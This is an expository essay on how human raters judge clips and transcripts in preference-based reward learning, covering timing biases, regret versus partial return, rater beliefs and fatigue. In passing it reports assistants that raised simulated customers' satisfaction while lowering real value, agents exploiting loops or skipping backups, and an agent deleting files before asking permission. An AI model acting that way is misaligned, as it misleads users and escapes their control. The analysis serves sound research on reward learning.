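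Psychology gives some reason to doubt that raters are indifferent to when events happen in a clip. According to the peak-end rule, as *PREFAB* (2026) defines it, people judge a past experience largely by its most intense point and its end, not by its average. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) applies the rule to video and warns that raters may favour the later, better-remembered parts of a clip. The researchers showed the two clips side by side so that neither came first, but raters still saw the end of each clip most recently.

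Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built this suspicion into a benchmark that tests training methods on simulated raters. One of these is "myopic" and scores a clip of $H$ steps as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,H-t}\, r_t, \quad \gamma = 0.9$$

With a discount of 0.9, the last step has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the step ten places before the last about 0.35. In a clip of 50 steps, the final ten carry about 65% of the total weight. Lee and colleagues chose this discount and did not estimate it from anyone's answers. The benchmark can therefore test whether a method copes with a rater who gives later steps more weight, but it is not evidence that real raters behave this way.

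*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real viewers. In this preregistered online study, participants watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, then bet money either on the robot or on a coin toss. Some videos showed a failure, such as a dropped object or a freeze, some showed a success, and others showed a failure followed by a success. A success straight after a failure had the same effect on the robot's perceived reliability as a success with no failure before it, so the later success seems to have cancelled the effect of the failure. However, participants were betting on what the robot would do next, and someone could reasonably trust a robot that has just succeeded while still preferring a clip with no failure.

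Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, let a model learn from human choices how much each moment counts. They replaced the plain sum with a weighted one:

$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

Here the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip, including later steps. The weights in a clip sum to 1. The researchers themselves made between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task, trained three kinds of reward model on the same answers, and then trained policies on each. The table shows average scores over eight runs. Scores for the first two groups of tasks are on a scale set by expert performance, and scores for the robot arm are success rates.

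| Tasks | Equal weights, each step judged alone | Equal weights, with history | Learned weights, with history | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The gain is large in the maze but small on the arm. In two example clips from the maze, the weights spiked when one robot turned right towards the goal and when another flipped over. Kim and colleagues also trained Hopper to do double backflips from 300 comparisons. Training failed with a reward model that scored each step alone, because it could not count rotations.

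This is good evidence that history matters, but weaker evidence that people give some moments more weight than others. The model with learned weights also had a different architecture from the models it was compared with, and it did well even on labels from a program that weighted all moments equally, so part of its advantage must come from being better at learning in general. The human labels often disagreed with the program's, and in some tasks the equal-weight models did worse on the human labels. But in the example that Kim and colleagues give, the human labels took into account which way the robot was heading, and the program's did not. That difference is in what the labels were based on, and it need not involve giving some moments more weight than others.

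*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 876 corrections made by 120 people supervising a robot arm. It tested two ideas about how the robot's behaviour seems to a person just before they step in. In one, the behaviour seems steadily worse, and in the other, inspired by the peak-end rule, it seems to improve to a peak and then drop. The steady decline predicted the time of the correction better, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.11 in the tests used to choose the models' settings. When the researchers shuffled the sequence of values that each model had assigned to the behaviour, prediction became significantly worse for five of the six models, so the order of the values mattered as well as the values themselves. People may weigh events differently when comparing two finished clips than when deciding when to interrupt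 a robot.

None of these studies put the same mishap early in one clip and late in another and compared the votes. This would be easy to do in a simulator. The mishap should be something with no lasting effect, such as a brief wobble. If the robot falls late in the clip, it also ends the clip on the floor, and raters may be reacting to where it ended up.

### The lag in live feedback

Raters can also give feedback while the robot is moving, by pressing a button for good or bad. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) surveys two well-known systems of this type, TAMER and COACH. The rater presses the button slightly after the behavior being judged. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), the paper on COACH, gives the typical delay as 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, which is 6 to 24 steps at 30 steps a second. If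 a robot knocks a cup and then steadies it, a "bad" meant for the knock could be applied to the steadying.

COACH assigns each press to what happened a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps a fading record of past decisions, called an eligibility trace, so that older ones receive some of the credit or blame. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) points out that TAMER, unlike COACH, treats the delay as uncertain and spreads the credit over a range of earlier moments according to a probability distribution. *Deep TAMER* (2017) tried two such distributions, one of them spread evenly from 0.28 to 4 seconds. Nine people each trained its agent to play Atari bowling in 15 minutes, and six of the agents played better than their trainers.

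The right delay depends on the task and the trainer. The original COACH experiments used 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports success with just over one second. That delay was one step in the later study, so it partly reflects the length of its time steps.

Comparing finished clips avoids the lag because the rater answers once, after watching. But the team loses the timing of the button press, which narrowed the complaint to a second or so of behaviour.

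### Speed, pauses and hesitation

People infer a lot about a robot from how it times its movements. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) varied only the timing of a robot arm as it carried a cup along a fixed path from a table to a handover point. First, 61 people each watched 8 of 20 versions and described the robot in their own words, such as "smooth", "careful" or "hesitant". The researchers turned these descriptions into seven-point scales, and 40 people then used these to rate a slow and a fast version, each with and without a pause.

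Pausing made the robot seem less competent, less confident and less natural, and made its disposition seem more negative. Moving faster made the robot seem more confident and the cup seem lighter, but had no significant effect on how competent the robot looked. Pausing affected perceived confidence more than speed did. The paused versions took the same total time as the others, so people were reacting to how the robot spent the time, not to a longer wait.

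A second experiment, also with 40 people, varied how the robot's speed changed along the way. Starting fast and then slowing down got the best average ratings for everything except the cup's weight, which the pattern didn't significantly affect. Participants often judged the slowdown by its apparent purpose, explaining that the robot was slowing down to hand over the object smoothly.

These were impressions of single videos, not choices between clips, but they still suggest a risk for training. If raters mark a robot down for pausing, the robot may learn from the reward model not to stop and check. Telling raters why the robot stopped might prevent this, though the study didn't test it. People seem to distinguish a pause from worse failures. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), participants ranked planning and grasping failures as similarly severe, and the researchers treated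 freezing as a low-severity failure.

People disagree about how fast a robot should move. Hostettler (2024), in *The Influence Of Demographic Variation On The Perception Of Industrial Robot Movements*, showed 930 people pairs of videos of an industrial arm and asked which movement they preferred. They clearly preferred smooth movement to nervous movement, but were almost evenly split between slow and fast. Of the men, 56.6% preferred fast, while 57.4% of the women preferred slow. People aged 30 and under leaned slightly towards fast, and older people towards slow.

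A reward model trained on those pooled votes would learn that speed hardly matters, although many raters may care about it. The participants had no task to judge the arm against, so the obvious remedy is to give raters one. *S-EPOA* instructs raters that a simulated cheetah should run as fast as possible and that, between clips of similar speed, they should choose the one in which it travelled further. Such an instruction replaces the raters' preference about speed with the researchers', which is fine for a running cheetah but less so for an arm that will work beside people.

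### Reading at one's own pace

Two clips of equal length get equal time on screen, but readers decide how long to spend on each answer. The eye- and mouse-tracking described earlier showed that they tend to linger near the start of a long answer. Chang and colleagues also found that people read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. When there was only one answer to read, they finished early and went back over parts they had already seen. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, only 17.7% of raters moved back and forth between the two answers. So in many votes on text, raters are probably comparing an answer they have just read with one they partly remember.

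This could give one position an advantage. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), human raters favoured the second answer by 5.1 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the later answer may have left a stronger impression, but stronger models may also have written more of the second answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024) tested this more cleanly by repeating 10% of the comparisons with the two answers swapped. Its human raters were over 90% consistent on average, and the remaining inconsistency also includes ordinary changes of mind, so any effect of position must have been small.

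Language models used in place of human raters can be much more sensitive to order. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four models on pairs of summaries. When the models had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent model and 53% for the least consistent. The AI judge in *PARIKSHA* was over 90% consistent, so order sensitivity depends on the model and the material.

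There is little evidence on how order affects ratings of robots. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), participants gave the first robot they saw an average rating of 3.86 and the second 3.35. The ratings varied widely between people, and the gap is in the opposite direction to the one in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Randomising the order stops the effect from systematically favouring one policy, though the effect remains in individual votes.

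Readers may also miss more errors late in a long answer, but none of these studies tested this by placing the same error at different points. Some teams avoid the problem by having people check an answer step by step. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), at least three people checked each chain of reasoning, marking each step as correct or incorrect until they reached the first mistake. This requires raters to read up to that point and shows where the reasoning first went wrong. But the later steps go unjudged, so the labels don't show whether the model went on to correct its mistake.

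Text has a speed when people wait for it to appear. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment that used the same model throughout and varied only the delay and the type of task. A modest delay, such as nine seconds, could make an answer seem more thoughtful, but a 20-second delay did not, and it frustrated some participants. People liked delays less in conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people spoke with animated characters, and most said they would use the fastest system and rejected the slowest.

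A delay can therefore make a chatbot look thoughtful, while a pause makes a robot arm look less competent. The studies used different people and tasks, and the robot paused partway through a movement while the chatbot paused before answering, so the contrast may have little to do with whether people were judging motion or text. Preference comparisons of text can avoid timing effects by showing both complete answers at the same moment.

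### What the rater's own time can reveal

People usually take longer over close choices, so the time they take could help to show how strong a preference is. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) builds on a standard account of this, the drift-diffusion model. The rater's leaning starts at zero and moves with random noise, drifting towards the better answer at a rate equal to the gap $d$ between the two rewards. When it reaches $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, the rater chooses. The probability of choosing the better answer then works out to the Bradley–Terry formula, and the average time to decide is

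$$\frac{\tanh(d/2)}{2d}$$

Decision time adds the most information when votes are lopsided. When the gap between two answers is 5, raters choose the better one 99.3% of the time, and when it is 8, they do so 99.97% of the time. A team would need thousands of votes to tell these two rates apart. But the average decision time falls from 0.099 to 0.062 in the model's units, a drop of more than a third.

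It is unclear whether this works for robot clips or long answers. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) tested the idea partly on simulations fitted to data from 39 people choosing between snacks, who could see both options at a glance. A team could subtract the fixed viewing time for a clip, but most of the time spent judging text goes on reading, which varies with the rater and the length of the answer. A very quick vote on text may also come from someone who skimmed.

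### For agents, order matters more than seconds

Suppose a coding agent clearing disk space asks the user whether it may delete a folder, gets a yes and deletes it. In a second transcript, the agent deletes the folder first, then asks and gets a yes. Both transcripts contain the same three steps and could take the same amount of time, but in the second the user had no chance to prevent the deletion. A reward model that scored each message or command on its own and added up the scores would give both transcripts the same total. To score them differently, the model has to take into account what came before the deletion, as Kim and colleagues' model does with movement.

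The same goes for the rater's display. A summary that lists the files changed under one heading and the questions asked under another hides whether the agent asked before it acted. Raters need the steps in their original order, and any excerpt has to include both the request for permission and the action it covers. This makes it risky to cut transcripts at a fixed length, as researchers do with video. Christiano and colleagues' rule still offers a starting point, but raters must understand the task and the state of the files before they can judge even one command. Because this takes a long time however short the excerpt is, the most efficient excerpt is probably much longer than a video clip, which adds to the time needed to judge transcripts.

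Elapsed time matters less, because how long the deletion took usually has no bearing on whether the agent should have done it. Replaying a run at its original speed could also lead raters to mistake a slow server for careful thought. But when a delay has consequences, such as a missed deadline or a customer left waiting, the display should state the delay so that raters can weigh it.

End effects could be a bigger problem for agents than for robots. A transcript usually ends with the agent's own report of success, and the bets in Violette and colleagues' study suggest that a good ending can cancel out an earlier failure. No study here tested this on transcripts. A team could do so by placing the same harmful step early in some runs and late in others, then comparing how often raters vote against the runs in each group. The team could also ask some raters to judge the risky step before they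 see the ending, to measure how much the ending sways them.

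## Deciding what question the rater is answering

Raters can take "Which is better?" to mean either which clip had the better results or which clip showed the agent making better decisions. The two answers usually match, but they can differ when a clip stops before the consequences arrive or when the result owes a lot to luck.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. The first clip shows the car heading for the wall and stops just before the crash. In the second, a crash looks likely from the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. If only events inside the clip count, the first is better, because nothing bad has happened yet. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would choose the second, because the driving was as good as the situation allowed.

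### Partial return and regret

Christiano and colleagues' formula judges a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it:

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_t r_t$$

Knox and colleagues propose regret instead, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. When chance plays no part in the task, it is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

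Here $V^*(s)$ is the most reward an agent could still collect from situation $s$ if it made no mistakes from then on. The part in brackets is the highest total the agent can still reach after the clip, so regret is the reward lost through the agent's decisions. Regret is zero if the agent makes no mistakes in the clip and positive otherwise.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step and starts 5 steps from its goal, so its best possible score is −5. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away.

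| | Ends 3 steps away | Ends 7 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Best possible from there | −3 | −7 |
| Best total still within reach | −5 | −9 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The regret model replaces the gap in total reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap in regret, so a rater is more likely to choose the clip with less regret. For this pair, it gives a 0.98 probability that a rater prefers the first clip. The partial return model gives 0.5, although one robot is walking the wrong way. Weighting some moments in a clip more than others wouldn't break the tie, because every step in both clips has the same penalty.

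The two models agree when both clips start from the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates raters who compare whole runs instead of clips, partly because partial return matches human judgments of short clips poorly. But a vote on a whole run gives less information about which step made the difference. For language agents, showing complete transcripts of the same task removes the problem of clips that stop too early, but not the effect of luck.

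### A shortcut that happened to work

Suppose a coding agent has to update a live customer database. If it makes a backup first, the update is safe and the run is worth 9. If it skips the backup, it finishes sooner and the run is worth 10, but one run in ten destroys records and is worth −100. On average, the shortcut is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.

A rater now compares a safe run with a run in which the shortcut worked. Judged by results, the shortcut wins by 10 to 9, and Bradley–Terry gives it 73% of the votes. To judge the decision, the rater needs a version of regret that allows for chance:

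$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

$Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the average total reward an agent would get if it took action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and acted optimally afterwards. Because $Q^*$ averages over all possible outcomes, a decision has the same regret whether or not it works out.

| | Backup first | Shortcut that worked | Shortcut that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 9 | 10 | −100 |
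| Regret | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Raters who judge by regret almost never vote for the shortcut. The simpler formula, which leaves out the averaging, would give the lucky run a regret of −1, a better score than a perfect decision gets. Knox and colleagues make the same point with a lottery ticket, which is a bad purchase even for the person who wins.

More votes won't necessarily correct the mistake. If raters judge results and see the shortcut succeed and fail at its usual rates, it still gets about 66% of the votes. A reward model that scores the command without the outcome as input would therefore learn to favour skipping the backup. A reward model that is given the outcome can learn that lost records are bad, but the safe run scores higher on average than the shortcut only if the model puts a failure more than 9 points below the safe run. With a gap that large, the votes are too lopsided to show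 whether it is large enough.

### Which model fits people's choices?

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The task was a simple game in which a delivery van moves around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and each move loses 1 or 2 depending on the road. Coins and roadblocks change the score slightly. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts, practised driving the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After removing people who had misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

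They measured fit with the same cross-entropy loss that trains reward models, where lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. These losses mean that the partial return model gave a typical answer a probability of about 54% and the regret model about 57%, against 50% for guessing. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual votes well.

In a second, more direct check, the researchers looked at pairs with the same gap in partial return and found that people still tended to prefer the van that had improved its position more, with a correlation of around 0.3. People were considering where the van started and ended up as well as what it collected on the way.

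The researchers then trained reward models on portions of the answers and worked out the best policy for each model. With about 180 answers or more, both kinds of model always led to nearly perfect driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to nearly perfect driving more often. The setup favored partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help it. Without that batch, the partial return model produced policies worse than driving at random.

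This is good evidence that people consider more than the events in a clip, at least in a small game whose rules they have just learned, but much weaker evidence that a team could train robots or language agents this way. To calculate regret, the training algorithm must estimate the best possible future under each reward function it considers. That is manageable on a grid with six reward features, but even there it was slower than using partial return, and training was unstable.

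### What the identifiability theorem proves

Knox and colleagues also prove that the regret model is identifiable. This means that unlimited votes generated by the model are always enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the one behind the votes.

The proof works because only clips without mistakes have zero regret. When the data include every possible pair of clips, these clips rank highest, and together they contain every action that a perfect agent might take. Any reward function that reproduces the votes must rank the same clips highest, so it leads to the same best policies.

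The theorem assumes that raters vote by regret and that every possible pair of clips of a given length appears infinitely often. It allows for random error in the votes, but not for raters who are systematically wrong about which decisions are good. It shows how much the votes could reveal under these assumptions, and the only evidence that people vote by regret comes from the van game.

Partial return has no such guarantee, and Knox and colleagues give three cases where it fails:

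- **Tasks that can end early.** Adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change the predicted votes between clips of equal length, but it can change the goal. In the walking example, changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step turns a robot that hurries to its goal into one that avoids it forever.
- **Votes without random error.** Suppose a safe choice gives 0 and a gamble gives either a win or −10, with equal chances. If a win is worth 11, the gamble is the better choice, and if it is worth 9, the safe choice is. Raters who judge results without error rank a win above safety and safety above a loss in both cases, so their votes can't tell the two apart. Raters who judge decisions would vote in opposite ways.
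- **Clips of a single step.** The votes contain no information about how much later rewards should count compared with immediate ones.

In the second case, where raters judge results, their inconsistency is useful because how often they choose the worse result shows how close the two values are. The first case helps explain why partial return needed the van game's extra pairs, in which one path reached the end of the game early and the other didn't.

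### Does a reward model score results or choices?

Standard training for language models uses the partial return formula. If raters actually vote by regret, the numbers that the reward model learns have a different meaning. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that they are advantages:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

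The advantage of a choice is its regret with the sign flipped, so the best choice in any situation scores 0 and worse ones score below 0. Under either reading, training fits numbers whose totals predict the votes, but their meaning depends on what the raters had in mind.

The early robot and game experiments give this some support. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) points out that the reward functions Christiano and colleagues learned partly reflected future rewards.

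For a single answer, the two readings give the same result. Suppose the best possible answer to a prompt is worth 7, and a rater compares answers worth 6 and 4. The regrets of these answers are 1 and 3. The gap is 2 either way, so both formulas give a probability of 0.88 that the rater prefers the first answer. The value of the best possible answer cancels out because both answers respond to the same prompt and nothing comes afterwards.

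Over many turns, this no longer holds. Suppose a user makes a vague request. The assistant can guess what the user means, which is worth 3 now and at most 2 later, or ask a question, which is worth 0 now and up to 8 later. A rater who judges the immediate result prefers the guess with probability 0.95, while a rater who judges the decision prefers the question with the same probability, because its best possible total is 8 and the guess's is 5.

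Rewards and advantages also have to be used differently. A reward covers only the current turn, so an agent has to add the rewards of later turns to choose well. If the scores are advantages, the agent can take the choice with the highest score, because an advantage already includes the later consequences. Systems such as ChatGPT were trained to get the highest score for each answer without counting later turns. Knox and colleagues argue that this is hard to justify if the scores are rewards but makes sense if they are advantages. Reading the scores as advantages might also explain why the method works so well despite an assumption about raters that looks wrong. They did not test this on language models, and their experiments used small grids and computer-generated votes.

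Adding up exact advantages as if they were rewards does no harm, because the best choice always scores 0 and every mistake scores below 0. But votes between clips of equal length don't determine the zero point. If every score is 1 too high, the best choice scores 1 at each step, so an agent can increase its total by never finishing. If every score is too low, the agent has a reason to stop early.

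Knox and colleagues found this in simulations. In 1,080 runs, they compared adding up the learned scores with taking the best-scoring choice each time. The two methods differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the researchers could predict which would do better from whether an agent could gain points by going round in a loop. Letting clips continue past the end of the task, where nothing more can happen, partly corrected the zero point. In a coding agent, the same error could appear as endless unnecessary testing or as giving up too soon.

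People may also judge unfinished reasoning by where they expect it to lead. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when two partial solutions have earned the same reward so far, a rater can prefer one because it looks more likely to end well. If so, a developer who collects votes on parts of a transcript should not assume that the votes measure only what those parts achieved.

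### Can a team choose which question raters answer?

Instead of finding a formula that fits raters, a team can try to get raters to fit the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, a paper they revised in 2026, tested three ways of doing this with the van game:

1. Show raters the numbers. Each path appeared with its partial return or its regret. This requires knowing the true rewards, so it only tests whether people can be influenced at all.
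2. Train raters to judge by one of the two measures. They learned to calculate it and practised on example pairs with feedback.
3. Reword the question. "Which path do you prefer?" became either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people's answers matched the researchers' target measure. The first figure in each cell comes from a comparison group without the intervention.

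| Intervention | People per group | Aiming for partial return | Aiming for regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing raters the numbers worked for both measures, and so did training them. Training had less effect for regret, partly because untrained people already tended to judge by regret. Trained raters also found regret more natural. They rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned on a scale from 1 to 7, and averaged 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return.

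The third row matters most in practice, because a team rarely knows the true rewards in the task it cares about and so has to train raters on another one. People learned the measure in the van game and then compared paths in a spaceship game with different rewards and penalties. Training in partial return carried over to the second game, but training in regret made no difference. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. Training in regret also had little room to improve the results, since the untrained group's choices already matched regret almost as often as trained raters' choices had in the van game.

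Rewording the question is the easiest option, and it moved people's answers about 10 percentage points towards partial return. The question about decision-making had no clear effect, and it did no better in a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. The share of answers that matched regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2%, which was not statistically significant. Another wording, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", made answers significantly more predictable from regret, although the researchers had designed it for a measure that includes luck. So a team can't assume that asking about decisions will stop raters from rewarding a lucky shortcut.

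These groups were small, and the researchers discarded the data of 33 of the 60 people in the first rewording experiment, which left mostly people who understood the game well. They also counted each person's roughly 50 answers as separate evidence in their significance tests, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

Changing the votes usually improved the policies trained on them, but not always. When people learned to judge by partial return in the van game, their votes matched the formula better but still produced poor policies. Too few of the random pairs in that experiment had one path that ended early, so the votes didn't determine the zero point. Adding 50 such pairs, labelled by a program, improved the results.

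### Do raters know what a good decision looks like?

The main objection to regret is that it is harder for raters to judge. Anyone can see that a car has scraped a wall, but judging the driver requires knowing what else the driver could have done. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model depends on people recognising good decisions, and that raters without expertise are less likely to do so.

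In the database example, a small error in the rater's estimate can lead to the wrong vote. Skipping the backup is the right decision if it works more than 99.1% of the time. A rater who thinks it works 99.5% of the time will vote for it, even when following perfect instructions to ignore the result. The true figure is 90%, but the rater can barely distinguish 90% from 99.5% after seeing one successful run.

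Marklund and Van Roy show how a rater's false belief can lead a training algorithm to infer the wrong goal. In their example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly. A rater wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the left edge of the map reappears on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which it moves left. If the algorithm uses the regret model with a correct map and assumes that the rater knows this map, it infers that something on the left is valuable.

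They suggest judging a clip by its bootstrapped return:

$$\sum_t r_t + V(s_{\text{end}})$$

This formula adds the rewards in the clip to $V$, the rewards the rater expects afterward. Unlike $V^*$ in the regret formula, $V$ can be wrong. The algorithm learns $r$ and $V$ separately, so the false belief about the map ends up in $V$ and the goal in $r$. In chess, a rater may like clips in which a player captures the queen, but only because this usually helps to win. With this formula, the algorithm can avoid learning the capture as a goal. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method recovers the rater's goals under certain assumptions, including that the rater's choices between clips are consistent with some imagined future. Their experiments used simulated choices, so they don't show how well the method works with people.

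However, bootstrapped return doesn't solve the problem of luck. It counts the rewards the agent received, so a shortcut that worked still beats the safe run by 10 to 9. *SP3O* proposes another compromise between partial return and regret, in which raters extrapolate from what they have seen and need to know less about how the environment works.

Raters also need to know who will carry out the decision. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a short road along a cliff and a longer one inland. The cliff road is the better choice for a perfect driver, but an agent that learns to take it and then steers imperfectly may go over the edge. Knox and colleagues' definition of regret assumes perfect driving after the choice.

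In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated rater believed it did. When the agent moved at random half the time, votes from a rater who assumed a perfect agent led to an average score of −8.45, and votes from a rater with the correct belief led to −7.36. Correct beliefs usually gave the best score, but when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, assuming a perfect agent led to 3.11 and the correct belief led to 1.47.

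They also tested whether real people take an agent's ability into account. Participants compared two videos of a simulated car driving legally, faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Beforehand, one group of 46 had watched the car drive well, another 46 had watched it crash, and another 46 had seen neither. Those who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the group that had seen neither, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. Still, the result suggests that a team should show raters a representative sample of the current agent's behavior, including its failures, before asking for votes.

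Language models pose a further difficulty because they can influence what their raters expect. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on feedback from simulated customers. When the customers gave feedback straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell. Both rose when customers saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving feedback. This is an argument for letting raters see results after all, since they then don't have to rely on a forecast that the assistant may have influenced.

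Raters who see only one result may again be judging luck, a problem the team can reduce by showing them several. For example, it could rerun the database update 20 times on a copy of the database and show raters how often it failed. If the update fails 10% of the time, 20 runs have an 88% chance of including at least one failure, compared with 10% for a single run. Rarer failures would need many more reruns, and some actions, such as sending an email to a customer, are hard to repeat realistically.

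Raters can also answer the two questions separately. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting one set of votes for each measure, because it is useful to know both that winning a lottery is better than losing and that buying a ticket is a bad idea. For the database agent, one rater could judge the finished work, and another, who hasn't seen how the run ended, could judge the decision to skip the backup.

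## Keeping raters attentive and measuring their consistency

Even when raters know what question to answer, their votes can get worse as they answer it hundreds of times. One person in the *FARPLS* interviews found comparing 36 pairs of robot videos "incredibly tedious". Votes can get worse for several reasons, which call for different remedies.

### Boredom, overload, drift and slips

Bored raters stop looking carefully. Overloaded raters pay attention but can't keep track of everything that matters. Raters whose criteria drift still judge each pair carefully, but by a different standard than they used an hour earlier. Any rater can also make a simple mistake, such as clicking the wrong button.

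| Problem | Likely trace in the data |
|---|---|
| Boredom | Long runs of the same answer and mistakes on easy pairs, both increasing over the session |
| Mental load | Slow answers and mistakes on complicated pairs, even early on |
| Drifting criteria | Answers to repeated pairs differ more when the repeats are further apart, and they change in one direction |
| Plain error | Answers to repeated pairs differ at a steady rate and in no particular direction |

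*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) studied three students who labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what guessing would give. Two of the students also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which suggests boredom.

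But drift could also explain the fall. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The late batches had both the longer runs and the longer gaps, so the two causes are hard to separate. Students who labelled the same tweet in the same minute may also have been sitting together.

Stiennon and colleagues used a simple check for drift in raters' criteria. Most of their batches included comparisons between summaries from one fixed model and summaries written by people. If raters began to favour one source more than before, their criteria were probably changing. The preference stayed roughly constant, although this check would not detect drift that affected both sources equally.

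Including pairs of identical items can help detect inattentive raters. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and some pairs contained the same answer twice. Raters gave these pairs the top score in 46 of 48 judgments. In a preference comparison, the right response to such a pair would be "equal". This test would not detect drift in a careful rater's criteria, because that rater would still recognize identical answers as equal.

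Mental load depends partly on how many questions the team asks about each pair. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which had people compare pairs of images, found that asking about six criteria at once was more tiring, so it used three.

### The FARPLS trial

After their interviews, the *FARPLS* researchers tested whether a better interface would make raters of robot motion more consistent. They recruited 42 people, mostly in their twenties and with little knowledge of robotics, to compare videos of a simulated arm moving a can. Half used a plain interface with two videos and a progress bar. The other half used the full system, which added four things:

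- buttons to replay key moments, such as a collision or the can's highest point
- charts showing how unusual a movement was in some respect, such as its path length
- a message after each repeated pair, which praised consistent raters and suggested a break to inconsistent ones
- a different order of pairs, starting with movements that differed clearly.

Each person judged 105 distinct pairs and 10 repeats, which the system picked at random from the pairs that the person had already judged.

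| | Plain interface | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency on repeats | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Average time per pair | 12 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Boredom, from 1 to 7 | 4.95 | 4.19 |
| Mental effort, from 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.81 | 5.29 |

The differences in consistency, time and boredom were statistically significant, but those in mental effort and confidence were not. The researchers suggest that users of the plain interface were overconfident, because they were less consistent but reported similar confidence. With 21 people in each group, though, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference in confidence.

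The two groups were also similarly worried about overlooking details. Yet when later taken through the list of features, 18 of the 21 raters in the plain-interface group said they had not considered power use, and 14 said they had not considered contact force. Asking raters whether they are missing anything is therefore a poor check.

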